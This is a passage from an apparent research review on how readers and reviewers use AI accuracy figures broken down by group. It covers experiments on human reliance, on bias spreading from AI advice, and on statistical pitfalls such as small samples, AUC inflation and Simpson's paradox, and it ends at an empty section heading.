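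The missing experiment could use models A and B from the worked example. Every participant would see a table of each model's accuracy on the majority and on the group, with a note that the group makes up 5% of inputs. One version would show nothing else, a second would add the overall scores, 95.65% and 95.00%, as a last row, and a third would print those scores in large type above the table. Participants would choose a model and then say from memory which one did worse on the group.

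Every version has to include the 5% figure, because readers without it may weight the two groups equally and reject model A by mistake. If only some versions included it, a change in choices might only mean that readers had a better idea of the totals. When every version includes it, the last-row and large-type versions contain the same information, so a difference in choices between them could only come from prominence.

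Among people who choose model A, the memory question would help separate those who missed the group's failures from those who saw and accepted them. Software that keeps each figure covered until the reader clicks on it would record what people looked at, and for how long, without eye-tracking equipment. The experiment would need nearly 400 people for each version to detect a drop from 50% to 40% in the share choosing model A. It is easy to recruit that many crowd workers but hard to recruit that many procurement staff, so it would make sense to start with crowd workers and use procurement staff to check any large effect.

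### Letting readers choose the breakdown

Some tools let readers choose which groups to look at instead of giving them a fixed overall score. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents software in which a user picks features such as race and sex. The software then marks every combination of those groups on a line, with one line for each measure. The average for the whole dataset is marked on the same line as a reference point rather than presented as the main result. The software also suggests groups with poor results.

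The paper's example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. A hypothetical data scientist who picks race and sex sees that COMPAS wrongly labelled 43% of African-American men as likely to reoffend, against an average of about 29%. The suggestions then include a group of 249 people, mostly white women facing felony charges, with a rate of 39%. The paper includes no test with real users, and it is uncertain whether they would draw the right conclusions, given how often Johnson's students named the wrong group.

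In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried their tool on practitioners. The tool reworks the leaderboard of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The researchers sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, by the topic of the question. About 30% of the questions concerned programming and AI, so those topics strongly affected the overall ranking. None of Anthropic's Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

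The tool lets readers pick the topics that matter to them, give some of them double weight and see how the ranking changes. Ten people with experience of AI models, including engineers, a credit analyst and a university lecturer, each spent 45 minutes choosing one of ten models for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on their chosen topics. Several removed subtopics unrelated to their work. They also handled small samples well. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in a narrow category because it came from so few votes, and another added related categories until there was enough evidence.

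This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group using the ordinary leaderboard, and the researchers didn't check whether the chosen models did the job any better. The breakdowns also depend on how accurately people vote. On mathematics questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one 74% of the time. The categories are topics, which software can infer from a question, but results for older users or Zulu speakers would require a record of who was asking.

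Weights can change the ranking when overall scores are close. In the worked example, model A falls below model B's 95% once the weight on the 5% group is a little over one and a half times its original value, and doubling the weight cuts A's score to 94.4%. A hospital that serves many members of the group can therefore raise the group's weight to make the ranking fit its patients. But someone who already prefers model A can leave the weights alone, or find a reason to lower them. One of Jung's participants noticed that a model was bad at comparing decimals but mentally discounted this weakness, reasoning that students could do that themselves. Another planned to show colleagues the resulting ranking to explain "why this is the best model for us".

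Jung and colleagues acknowledge that readers may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A team could guard against this by agreeing on the weights before anyone sees a ranking, but the tool updates the ranking with every change, which makes it easy to choose weights after seeing the rankings they produce.

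## What reviewers do with group accuracy while checking single cases

Many reviewers, such as radiologists, loan officers and recruiters, accept or override AI outputs one at a time and never choose between models. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and overriding wrong ones. Nobody does this perfectly, because reviewers don't know which outputs are wrong, but they can compare the AI's accuracy on that type of case with their own.

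Suppose a clinician who is 85% accurate on every type of patient works with model A from the worked example. If the clinician knows only the overall score of 95.65%, the best policy is to accept every answer. If the clinician also knows that A is 70% accurate on the group, they should accept A's answers on the majority and use their own judgment on the group. Accuracy on the group then rises from 70% to 85%, and overall accuracy from 95.65% to 96.4%. In practice, people often respond to an overall score in ways that have little to do with the case they are reviewing.

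### What people do with an overall score

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked US crowd workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 people did this 40 times. The researchers gave some no accuracy figure and told the rest that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They picked 40 events on which all four models made the same predictions, so only the stated figure differed between participants.

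Halfway through, participants saw how accurate they and the model had been on the first 20 events. The model's score was always 80%. Before this feedback, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, but only 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

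Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied how well the model did in the first half. When it was right only 55% of the time, people who had been told it was 60% accurate and people who had been told 90% followed it about equally often afterwards. When it was right every time, the stated accuracy still affected how often people followed it. When the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they had some effect even after the model had done badly. Participants also seem to have compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

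So experience can correct a misleading overall score, but these participants had a screen that kept count for them. The screen also gave a single figure for 20 cases, so it could not have shown that the model was weak on a particular type of case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes what happens without such help. Students who got feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant learned to rely less on the bad assistants. In a second experiment, 144 psychology undergraduates got no feedback and did not learn to do this. Helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants all moved students' confidence towards the assistant's position by 43 to 46 percentage points. The students noticed that the helpful assistant was wrong less often, but this did not change how much they relied on it. Radiologists who find out months later, or never, whether a reading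 was right are closer to the students in the second experiment.

Stating a machine's accuracy can make people trust it more even when that accuracy is poor. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with a machine's help. They trusted the machine more when they read that it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, than when they read nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost removed the effect. However, in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found that familiar analogies made a stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving people's reliance on the system.

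An overall score can also outweigh information about the case at hand. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in each prediction did.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions on three tasks, with 25 crowd workers for each combination of task and condition (no AI, AI alone, or AI with descriptions). They simulated the AI, fixing its answers so that everyone saw the same number of errors. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five items of one weak type (40%) and one of the five items of the other (20%). Its true accuracy was 22 out of 30, or 73.3%, rather than the stated 90%. Making the stated figure true without changing the ten weak items would have required 130 items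 in all, too many for one session.

For reviews, the descriptions on the ten weak items were similar to "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For images, they stated roughly that the AI confused two classes 80% of the time. The table lists the significant results, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Task | Weak types (AI 40% accurate; AI 20% accurate) | All 30 items | 20 ordinary items | Ten weak items |
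|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hotel review genuine or fake? | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | AI with descriptions beat no AI (by 6 to 22) | AI beat no AI, with or without descriptions | No differences |
| Which of ten scenes does a satellite image show? | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No differences | AI beat no AI, with or without descriptions | No differences |
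| Which of ten birds is this? | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | AI with descriptions beat no AI (by 0 to 16) | AI beat no AI, with or without descriptions | On woodpeckers, AI alone did worse than either of the others |

Workers who had an AI with descriptions did better than workers with no AI in two of the three tasks, but that comparison mixes the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI. It is fairer to compare the AI with and without descriptions, and Cabrera and colleagues report no significant overall difference between those conditions in any task. After they excluded inattentive workers, each condition had about 23 people, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

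The description helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People without an AI could usually tell a red-headed woodpecker, whose head is entirely red, from a red-bellied one, whose head is not. People who saw only the AI's answers, four out of five of which were wrong, did significantly worse. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. The description removed the harm the AI had done, but there is no sign that it helped people do better than those without an AI.

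The harm is not limited to birds. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults machine recommendations on two tasks, comparing the sizes of large crowds and identifying similar-looking animals. People trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly got right. Neither knowing a lot about machine learning nor being told that the system was unsure of its prediction prevented this.

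### Overriding known failures and relying more elsewhere

Cabrera and colleagues think descriptions lead people to override the AI on the types of case where they know it fails, as they did with the woodpeckers, and to accept its answers more readily everywhere else. On the 20 ordinary hotel reviews, workers with the AI alone beat unaided workers by 3 to 24 points, and workers who also had descriptions beat unaided workers by 10 to 31 points, even though none of those reviews came with a description. The researchers suggest that people find an AI more dependable on other cases when its errors fall into known, predictable types.

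The researchers call this the more consistent of the two effects, but the evidence is weak. The midpoints of those two ranges differ by seven points for reviews but only one point for satellite images. For birds, people with and without descriptions did not differ significantly on the ordinary items. Descriptions also didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

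Relying more on the AI elsewhere can matter more than overriding it, as some arithmetic shows. Unaided workers were right about 56% of the time on reviews and about 90% on satellite images. If their accuracy within each task was the same for every type of item, three simple policies would have given the following overall results.

| Policy | Hotel reviews | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 56% | 90% |
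| Accept every AI answer | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Accept the AI on ordinary items, ignore it on weak types | 82% | 93.3% |

On reviews, accepting the AI's answers on ordinary items adds 26 points to an unaided worker's accuracy. Ignoring the AI on the types of items it handles poorly, rather than accepting every answer, adds fewer than nine points. On satellite images, even the best policy adds little, because people were already good at the task and corrected most of the AI's mistakes without prompting.

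The reviews also show why knowing that the AI is weak does not help someone who cannot do the task. A worker who is right 56% of the time can replace a bad answer only with one that is slightly better than a guess. But this task had only two possible answers, so workers could have reversed the AI's answer. If the AI is 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks and calls one of them genuine, it is probably fake. A worker who reversed the AI's answer on all ten weak items would have got seven of them right without reading the reviews, and 26 of 30 overall. Workers with descriptions did no better on those items than anyone else. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that these workers didn't know whether to override the AI. If so, the description should recommend an action as well as giving a percentage.

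When a task has ten possible answers, ruling out the AI's answer still leaves nine, unless the description of the AI names the class it confuses with the right one. Many real tasks have many possible answers. A junior doctor might learn from a description of model A that its diagnoses are often wrong for a group of patients, but would still have to work out the right diagnosis.

Newer experiments also found it difficult to get people to correct an AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgment should have been most useful. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was correct. When it was incorrect, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance.

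*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of displaying advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. Between the two most different displays, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of incorrect advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. These rates correspond to sensitivities of about 0.3 and 0.4 on the signal detection scale, where 0 means that people cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The display mainly changed how often people agreed with the AI, with little effect on their ability to judge when it was right.

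A behaviour description should do better than a new layout, because the description differs from case to case. A general statement of an AI's limits is somewhere in between. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 UK adults to judge an AI's output on 15 photographs of skin lesions. They compared five introductions to the system, one of which explained that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual outputs matched the AI's real performance. The ratings did not get closer as people saw more of the 15 cases, and the set of cases they saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

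Behaviour descriptions also carry a risk that Cabrera and colleagues did not test, because a description can cover only failures that somebody has found. In their experiment, extra reliance on the AI for the ordinary items was harmless because the AI was 95% accurate on them. If those items had included another, undiscovered group on which the AI often failed, people who took the lack of a description as reassurance would have accepted more of the AI's wrong answers.

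### When the advice favours one group

Every item in those tasks had a right answer that an attentive worker might have found. Bias in an AI's advice can be harder to catch, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied this with 528 US adults recruited online, who chose job candidates to interview. Each round had five CVs, all from men. Four of the men were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Names and memberships of student and community groups signalled race, and earlier raters had judged the four qualified men's work histories to be about equally strong.

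Participants had four minutes to pick three people. Anyone who left out the unqualified man had to take two of one race and one of the other. They did one round without AI and then three with simulated AI recommendations, in random order. One set recommended a candidate of each race, another had a bias modelled on how real language models rank CVs, and a third recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. After exclusions, 1,526 decisions remained.

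| Share of decisions favouring white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| AI recommended one candidate of each race | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| AI recommended only the white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| AI recommended only the other candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

A figure of 90% means that people chose both white candidates and one of the others nine times out of ten, not that 90% of the chosen candidates were white. When the bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did. People who rated the AI's advice as poor still followed it. When the AI recommended only the other candidates for high-status jobs, they were 44.6 points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

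The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The four candidates were equally good and time was limited, so participants lost nothing by accepting its recommendation. Each person saw the most biased version only once, so few could have noticed a pattern. But real recruiters also face close choices, and a bias that affects only those choices can still exclude many people. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to shift choices against stereotypes by about 13%, though none of the individual comparisons was significant.

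Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were equally likely to follow a fair AI and a discriminatory one, so they were no better than Wilson's participants at singling out biased advice. But they largely ignored the AI's advice, according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), whereas Wilson's participants mostly took it. The professionals may have had firmer views, or the choices may have been less evenly balanced. Ignoring the AI leaves any biases the reviewers already have in place. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

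### Commands and flags

The wording of advice can determine how much of its bias reaches the decision. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

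Some participants had no AI. The others got advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag indicating that the model had detected a risk of violence. Leaving a case unflagged was equivalent to recommending medical help.

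The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means participants treated the groups alike. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in similar cases.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | Clinicians: African-American men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Non-experts: African-American men | Non-experts: Muslim men |
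|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased AI, commands | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased AI, flags | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for commands were significantly different from 1. Clinicians were about as susceptible as non-experts, and the biased commands made both groups treat people unequally when they had not done so on their own. (Adam and colleagues note that stating race and religion outright may have put participants on their guard, so a subtler cue might have revealed some bias without AI.)

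Flags prevented the bias from spreading, but partly by reducing the AI's influence in general. Non-experts were much more likely to call the police when the unbiased model's output was a command to do so (odds ratio 2.87), but its flags had no significant effect on them. Clinicians came closer to appropriate reliance, tending to follow flags from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57) but not from the biased one (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended the police so often. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between the clinicians' two odds ratios is borderline statistically significant, so the result needs repeating before a hospital relies on flags to protect patients from a biased model.

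### A wider gap from an equally accurate AI

An AI's own accuracy on each group can also give a false picture of the decisions people make with it. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested an AI that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. Doctors in 39 countries looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could add it to their list, put it at the top or ignore it. After each image, they learned the right answer. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was not perfect, but not how accurate it was. One version was right 47% of the time. The second was right 84% of the time because the researchers had secretly corrected most of its mistakes.

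The doctors had a hard task because they saw only one photograph and had no list of options. On the eight main diseases, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time without the AI and 36% with the weaker version of the AI. Primary-care doctors were right 13% and 22% of the time. Without the AI, dermatologists were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, and primary-care doctors were three points less accurate. The AI widened the gap for primary-care doctors by five points. The researchers found no significant widening for dermatologists.

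The AI's suggestions were right about as often on dark skin as on light, so the extra gap must come from how primary-care doctors used them. Groh and colleagues think the AI prompted doctors to consider diseases they then had to rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Primary-care doctors who mostly saw white patients were already seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light before they saw any suggestion. As with the hotel reviews, the AI helped people less when they could not judge its answers.

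Knowing the AI's accuracy by skin tone might have helped these doctors in an unusual way, by giving them reason to trust it more. Even the weaker version was right much more often than they were, and it was as accurate on dark skin as on light skin. Groh and colleagues did not tell the doctors how accurate the AI was, to avoid influencing how often they followed it, so the experiment cannot show whether the information would have narrowed the gap.

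Other details of the screen mattered at least as much as skin tone. The researchers randomly reversed the order of the three buttons for responding to a suggestion. When the button for making the suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the bottom, doctors pressed it nine percentage points less often, and their leading diagnoses were less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and seven for primary-care doctors.

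An AI's designers sometimes remove group information in the hope of fairer decisions, but this can leave a reviewer's own beliefs untouched. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, set this out in a formal model. Suppose a reviewer believes that two equally large groups differ by δ on average, when the true difference is Δ. If the AI gives one average for both groups, the reviewer adjusts the estimate for each group by the same amount, so the believed difference is still δ. If it gives a separate average for each group, then the expected difference becomes

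(1 − k)δ + kΔ

where k, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the reviewer gives to the AI's figures. It is larger when the reviewer is less certain and when the figures come from more data. The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally uncertain about both groups and combines the evidence rationally.

Gillis and colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment whose results they call preliminary. Participants estimated people's scores on a maths test from their age, gender and education, with the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men, although women had done better on the test. When the guide gave separate averages for men and women, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero, so participants still did not rate women higher.

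## How results broken down by group can mislead a reader

The separate averages in the maths-test experiment were sound and easy to interpret, but breakdowns in evaluation reports are usually harder to interpret. A careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion even when every figure is correct. Some groups are too small to measure well, and some have cases that are harder to predict. Two vendors may have tested their systems on different mixes of cases. The categories in the table may also have little to do with where a system fails.

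### Small groups and chance gaps

Suppose a system gets 40 of a group's 50 cases right. The standard error of that 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 69% to 91%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. In the worked example, the group had 500 inputs, so model A's 70% was accurate to within about 4 points, which is small next to a 27-point gap. If the test set were a tenth of the size, the margin would be about 13 points.

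The more groups a table has, the more likely it is that one looks bad by luck. If a system is equally accurate on 20 independent groups, and a reader tests each for a difference at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For the 32 combinations of gender, age and race in the diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used, it would be 81%. (Overlapping groups, such as women and people over 80, are not independent, which usually lowers the figure somewhat.)

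Worst-group performance is especially sensitive to chance because it reports only the lowest score. If a system's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups and the test set has 50 cases from each, the lowest of the 20 measured scores will average about 81.5%. A reader could conclude that the system does worse on one group when it is equally accurate on all of them.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of groups, but this makes real failures easier to miss. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 80% on one group of 50 and 90% on everyone else. An ordinary test would detect that gap about 56% of the time, but only about 19% of the time after correction for 20 groups.

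People tend to underrate how much sample size matters. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described asking students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller one would, because small samples tend to stray further from 50%. Only 21 of 95 students chose it, while 53 thought the two hospitals would record about the same number. Reading an evaluation report is different from solving a probability puzzle, though, and Jung's practitioners sensibly ignored a perfect win rate that came from a handful of votes. They could see how many votes there were, so a report should at least print the number of cases beside each score.

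The number of examples can overstate the evidence when many of them come from the same person. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of five speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of Black and white speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender together affected errors in ways that their separate effects did not explain. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and one person's recordings tend to resemble each other. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the evidence for this combined effect disappeared, although the separate effects of race and gender remained.

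### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Herlihy and colleagues' main proposal, structured regression, steadies the estimates for small groups by using information from related ones. It starts from a single score for everyone and adds adjustments. In the diabetes data, there is one adjustment for each race, age band and gender, and one for each of the 32 combinations. Seven more cover matters such as how often a group's patients had recently been in hospital. The method then chooses the adjustments that minimise

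Σ (estimate_a − raw score_a)² / σ_a² + λ × (total size of the adjustments)

where the sum runs over the groups and σ_a² is the variance of group a's raw score, which is larger for smaller groups. The first term keeps the estimates close to the data, especially where the data are plentiful. The second penalises adjustments, so the method makes one only if it improves the fit enough. If λ is zero, every group keeps its raw score, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same score. The researchers chose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. It departs from what those groups suggest only if the six patients' own results are different enough.

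A simpler method called empirical Bayes was about as accurate, and its arithmetic is easier to follow:

estimate_a = m + (raw score_a − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ_a²)

Here m is the typical score, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true scores. Suppose m is 90% and τ is 5 points. A group of 50 that scores 80% has an estimated true score of 85.6%, about halfway back to the typical score. A group of 500 with the same score has an estimate of 81.1%, because a larger group's raw score is more reliable.

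To test structured regression, the researchers treated results from 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions from them. Its estimates were much closer to the truth than raw scores, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Statisticians use similar methods in drug trials, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) discusses versions for checking whether a treatment works consistently across 10 to 30 groups.

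The gain in accuracy comes from accepting some bias towards the average. This works well across many groups, but it makes the system's performance look too good for a small group on which it fails. A report that uses such a method should therefore also give the raw score and the number of cases. It also should not present a lack of detectable differences as equality. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between groups in false negative rates, the share of patients needing follow-up care whom the model missed, but concluded that the samples were too small to settle the matter.

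### Groups whose cases are harder to predict

A real gap between groups also doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves one group badly. Suppose a symptom can be mild or severe, and in each of two groups, 10% of people with the mild form and 60% of people with the severe form have a certain disease. If the symptom is the model's only input, the most accurate policy is to flag the severe cases and clear the mild ones. Each group has 1,000 people, but group 1 has 100 severe cases and group 2 has 500.

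| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who have the disease) | 15% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Share of sick people flagged | 40% | 86% |
| Share of healthy people flagged by mistake | 5% | 31% |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 60% | 60% |

The model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same symptom, and no model with the same information could be more accurate for either group, yet accuracy differs between the groups by 12 points. A reader would conclude that the model fails group 2 if they looked at accuracy, but group 1 if they looked at the share of sick people flagged. Unless a new test could tell the severe cases apart, a developer could make accuracy equal only by giving group 1 worse predictions.

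Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, used causal diagrams to describe six ways groups can differ, for example in their symptoms, in how common a disease is, or in how the same disease shows itself. In all six, a model that makes the best possible prediction for everyone can still perform better on average for some groups than for others, however much representative data the developers collect.

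They recommend adding a "controlled evaluation" to the ordinary breakdown. The evaluator reweights the whole population to resemble the group in some respect, then compares the reweighted score with the group's score. In the example, the model is right about 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones. Weighting mild and severe cases equally, to match group 2's mix, gives 75%. That is also group 2's accuracy, so the difference in symptoms explains the whole gap. If the model did worse on group 2 than on other people with the same symptoms, some of the gap would remain.

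Pfohl and colleagues warn that a remaining gap of zero does not show that the model is sound. Suppose the training data had included so few severe cases that the model often missed them, and its accuracy fell to 40% on severe cases and 65% on group 2. Its accuracy on the reweighted population would also be 65%, because it would be just as bad at severe cases in group 1. The gap would then appear to come from symptoms, although better training would fix much of it.

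Evaluators also have to choose what to control for. Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on models that used US census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's other characteristics explained much more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

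Comparing results between groups assumes that the test data represent the people the model will serve. If a hospital's records leave out sick people from one group because they were never referred, a model can predict the outcomes in those records well and still be wrong about the group. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that is best for each group in the records is also best for each group in the population it will serve if inclusion in the records depends only on group membership or on the characteristics that the model uses. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with either of those, the comparison between groups can be misleading, and nobody can detect this from the records alone. A report should therefore explain how people came to be in the test data.

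Readers may be too quick to explain a gap between groups by saying that one group's cases are harder. Tong's respondents tended to rate a system as fairest when it kept an existing gap, though they had no evidence that the gap was unavoidable. And if group 2 has more severe symptoms because its members see doctors later, that delay is still an injustice, even though no change to the model would remove it.

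### A better score for the disadvantaged group

Differences in the mix of cases can also make a model look better than it is for a disadvantaged group. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be taking opioids months later. Their data covered 24,040 patients in Michigan, of whom 1,175 (4.9%) were Black. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although researchers expect models to do worse on groups with so little data.

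A model's AUC tends to be higher when patients vary more in risk, because it is easier to rank patients at very high and very low risk than patients who are much alike. In the worked example above, the same model would have an AUC of 0.68 on group 1 and 0.77 on group 2, even though it is less accurate on group 2. Black patients in the Michigan data varied more than White patients in their pain, other illnesses and predicted risk.

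To test this explanation, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with White patients who had similar characteristics. The AUC for White patients was 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two, and the difference from Black patients was no longer statistically significant. A second model had shown a similar pattern, with an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients. That gap could have been due to chance, and it also shrank after matching.

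Matching closed only about a third to a half of the first model's gap. The rest was no longer statistically significant, partly because the matched comparison included far fewer White patients. Ladhania and colleagues also acknowledge that matching cannot account for unrecorded characteristics, such as individual access to care. Still, the higher AUC clearly did not mean that Black patients were better off. More of them kept taking opioids (26%, compared with 20% of White patients), and the model was more likely to flag those who did not. The researchers recommend publishing a matched comparison whenever a report breaks down AUC by group.

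### When the better system has the lower overall score

Suppose two vendors each test a scan-reading system on their own set of 1,000 scans. Portable scanners produce poorer images, and vendor D's test set has more scans from them.

| | Routine scans | Portable scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor C | 855 of 900 right (95%) | 70 of 100 right (70%) | 92.5% |
| Vendor D | 485 of 500 right (97%) | 375 of 500 right (75%) | 86.0% |

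D's system is better on both kinds of scan and worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The best-known real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the stylised version in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, both faculties admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university admitted 84% of men and 78% of women overall because more women applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

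A hospital choosing between C and D should weight each system's group results by the hospital's mix of scans. If 20% of its scans are portable, it can expect 90.0% accuracy from C and 92.6% from D. It can calculate this only if the vendors publish their results for each group. Testing both systems on the same scans would also prevent the reversal, because a system that is more accurate on every group must then be more accurate overall.

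Results broken down by group can be more misleading than the overall score if the systems themselves decide which group a case belongs to. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each labels its answers as confident or unsure. The first is right on 855 of 900 confident answers (95%) and 60 of 100 unsure ones (60%). The second is right on 490 of 500 confident answers (98%) and 400 of 500 unsure ones (80%). The second is more accurate in both groups, but it got 890 questions right overall and the first got 915. The second model's confident answers are more accurate because it used that label for easier questions. A fair comparison needs groups that were fixed before either model saw the questions.

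Experiments suggest that people often let the overall figure override the group results. In *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference* (2003), Fiedler and colleagues had participants assess men's and women's success at two universities. Women were less successful than men overall but more successful at each university. In the first five experiments, participants generally believed that women also did worse at each university, even when motivated to think hard. In the last three, participants could handle the problem once the researchers shifted attention from gender toward the universities, with cues about timing that clarified what caused what.

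These experiments were about people rather than AI systems, but they suggest that readers who know a system's overall score may assume that it describes each group too. In *Causal paradox*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (1995) tested 84 students on problems such as whether irradiation affects tropical fruit, and found that students' prior assumptions about causes also shaped how they read this kind of data. A report can help readers by explaining why a feature matters, for example that portable scanners produce blurrier images.

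The same problem arises when one system's results change over time. A hospital may find that accuracy fell between two quarters, even though the system improved on every type of scan, because more of the scans were portable ones, on which the system is less accurate. Armstrong and Wattenberg propose a "comet chart" for such data in *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox*. The chart plots each group's size on one axis and its rate on the other, and draws a streak from the group's old position to its new one, so a reader can see changes in both the mix and performance.

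Combining results can also hide harm without reversing anything. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one characteristic makes it more biased about others. Results combined across contexts showed no such side effect, but splitting them by context revealed significant losses in ambiguous cases for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

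### Failures outside the standard categories

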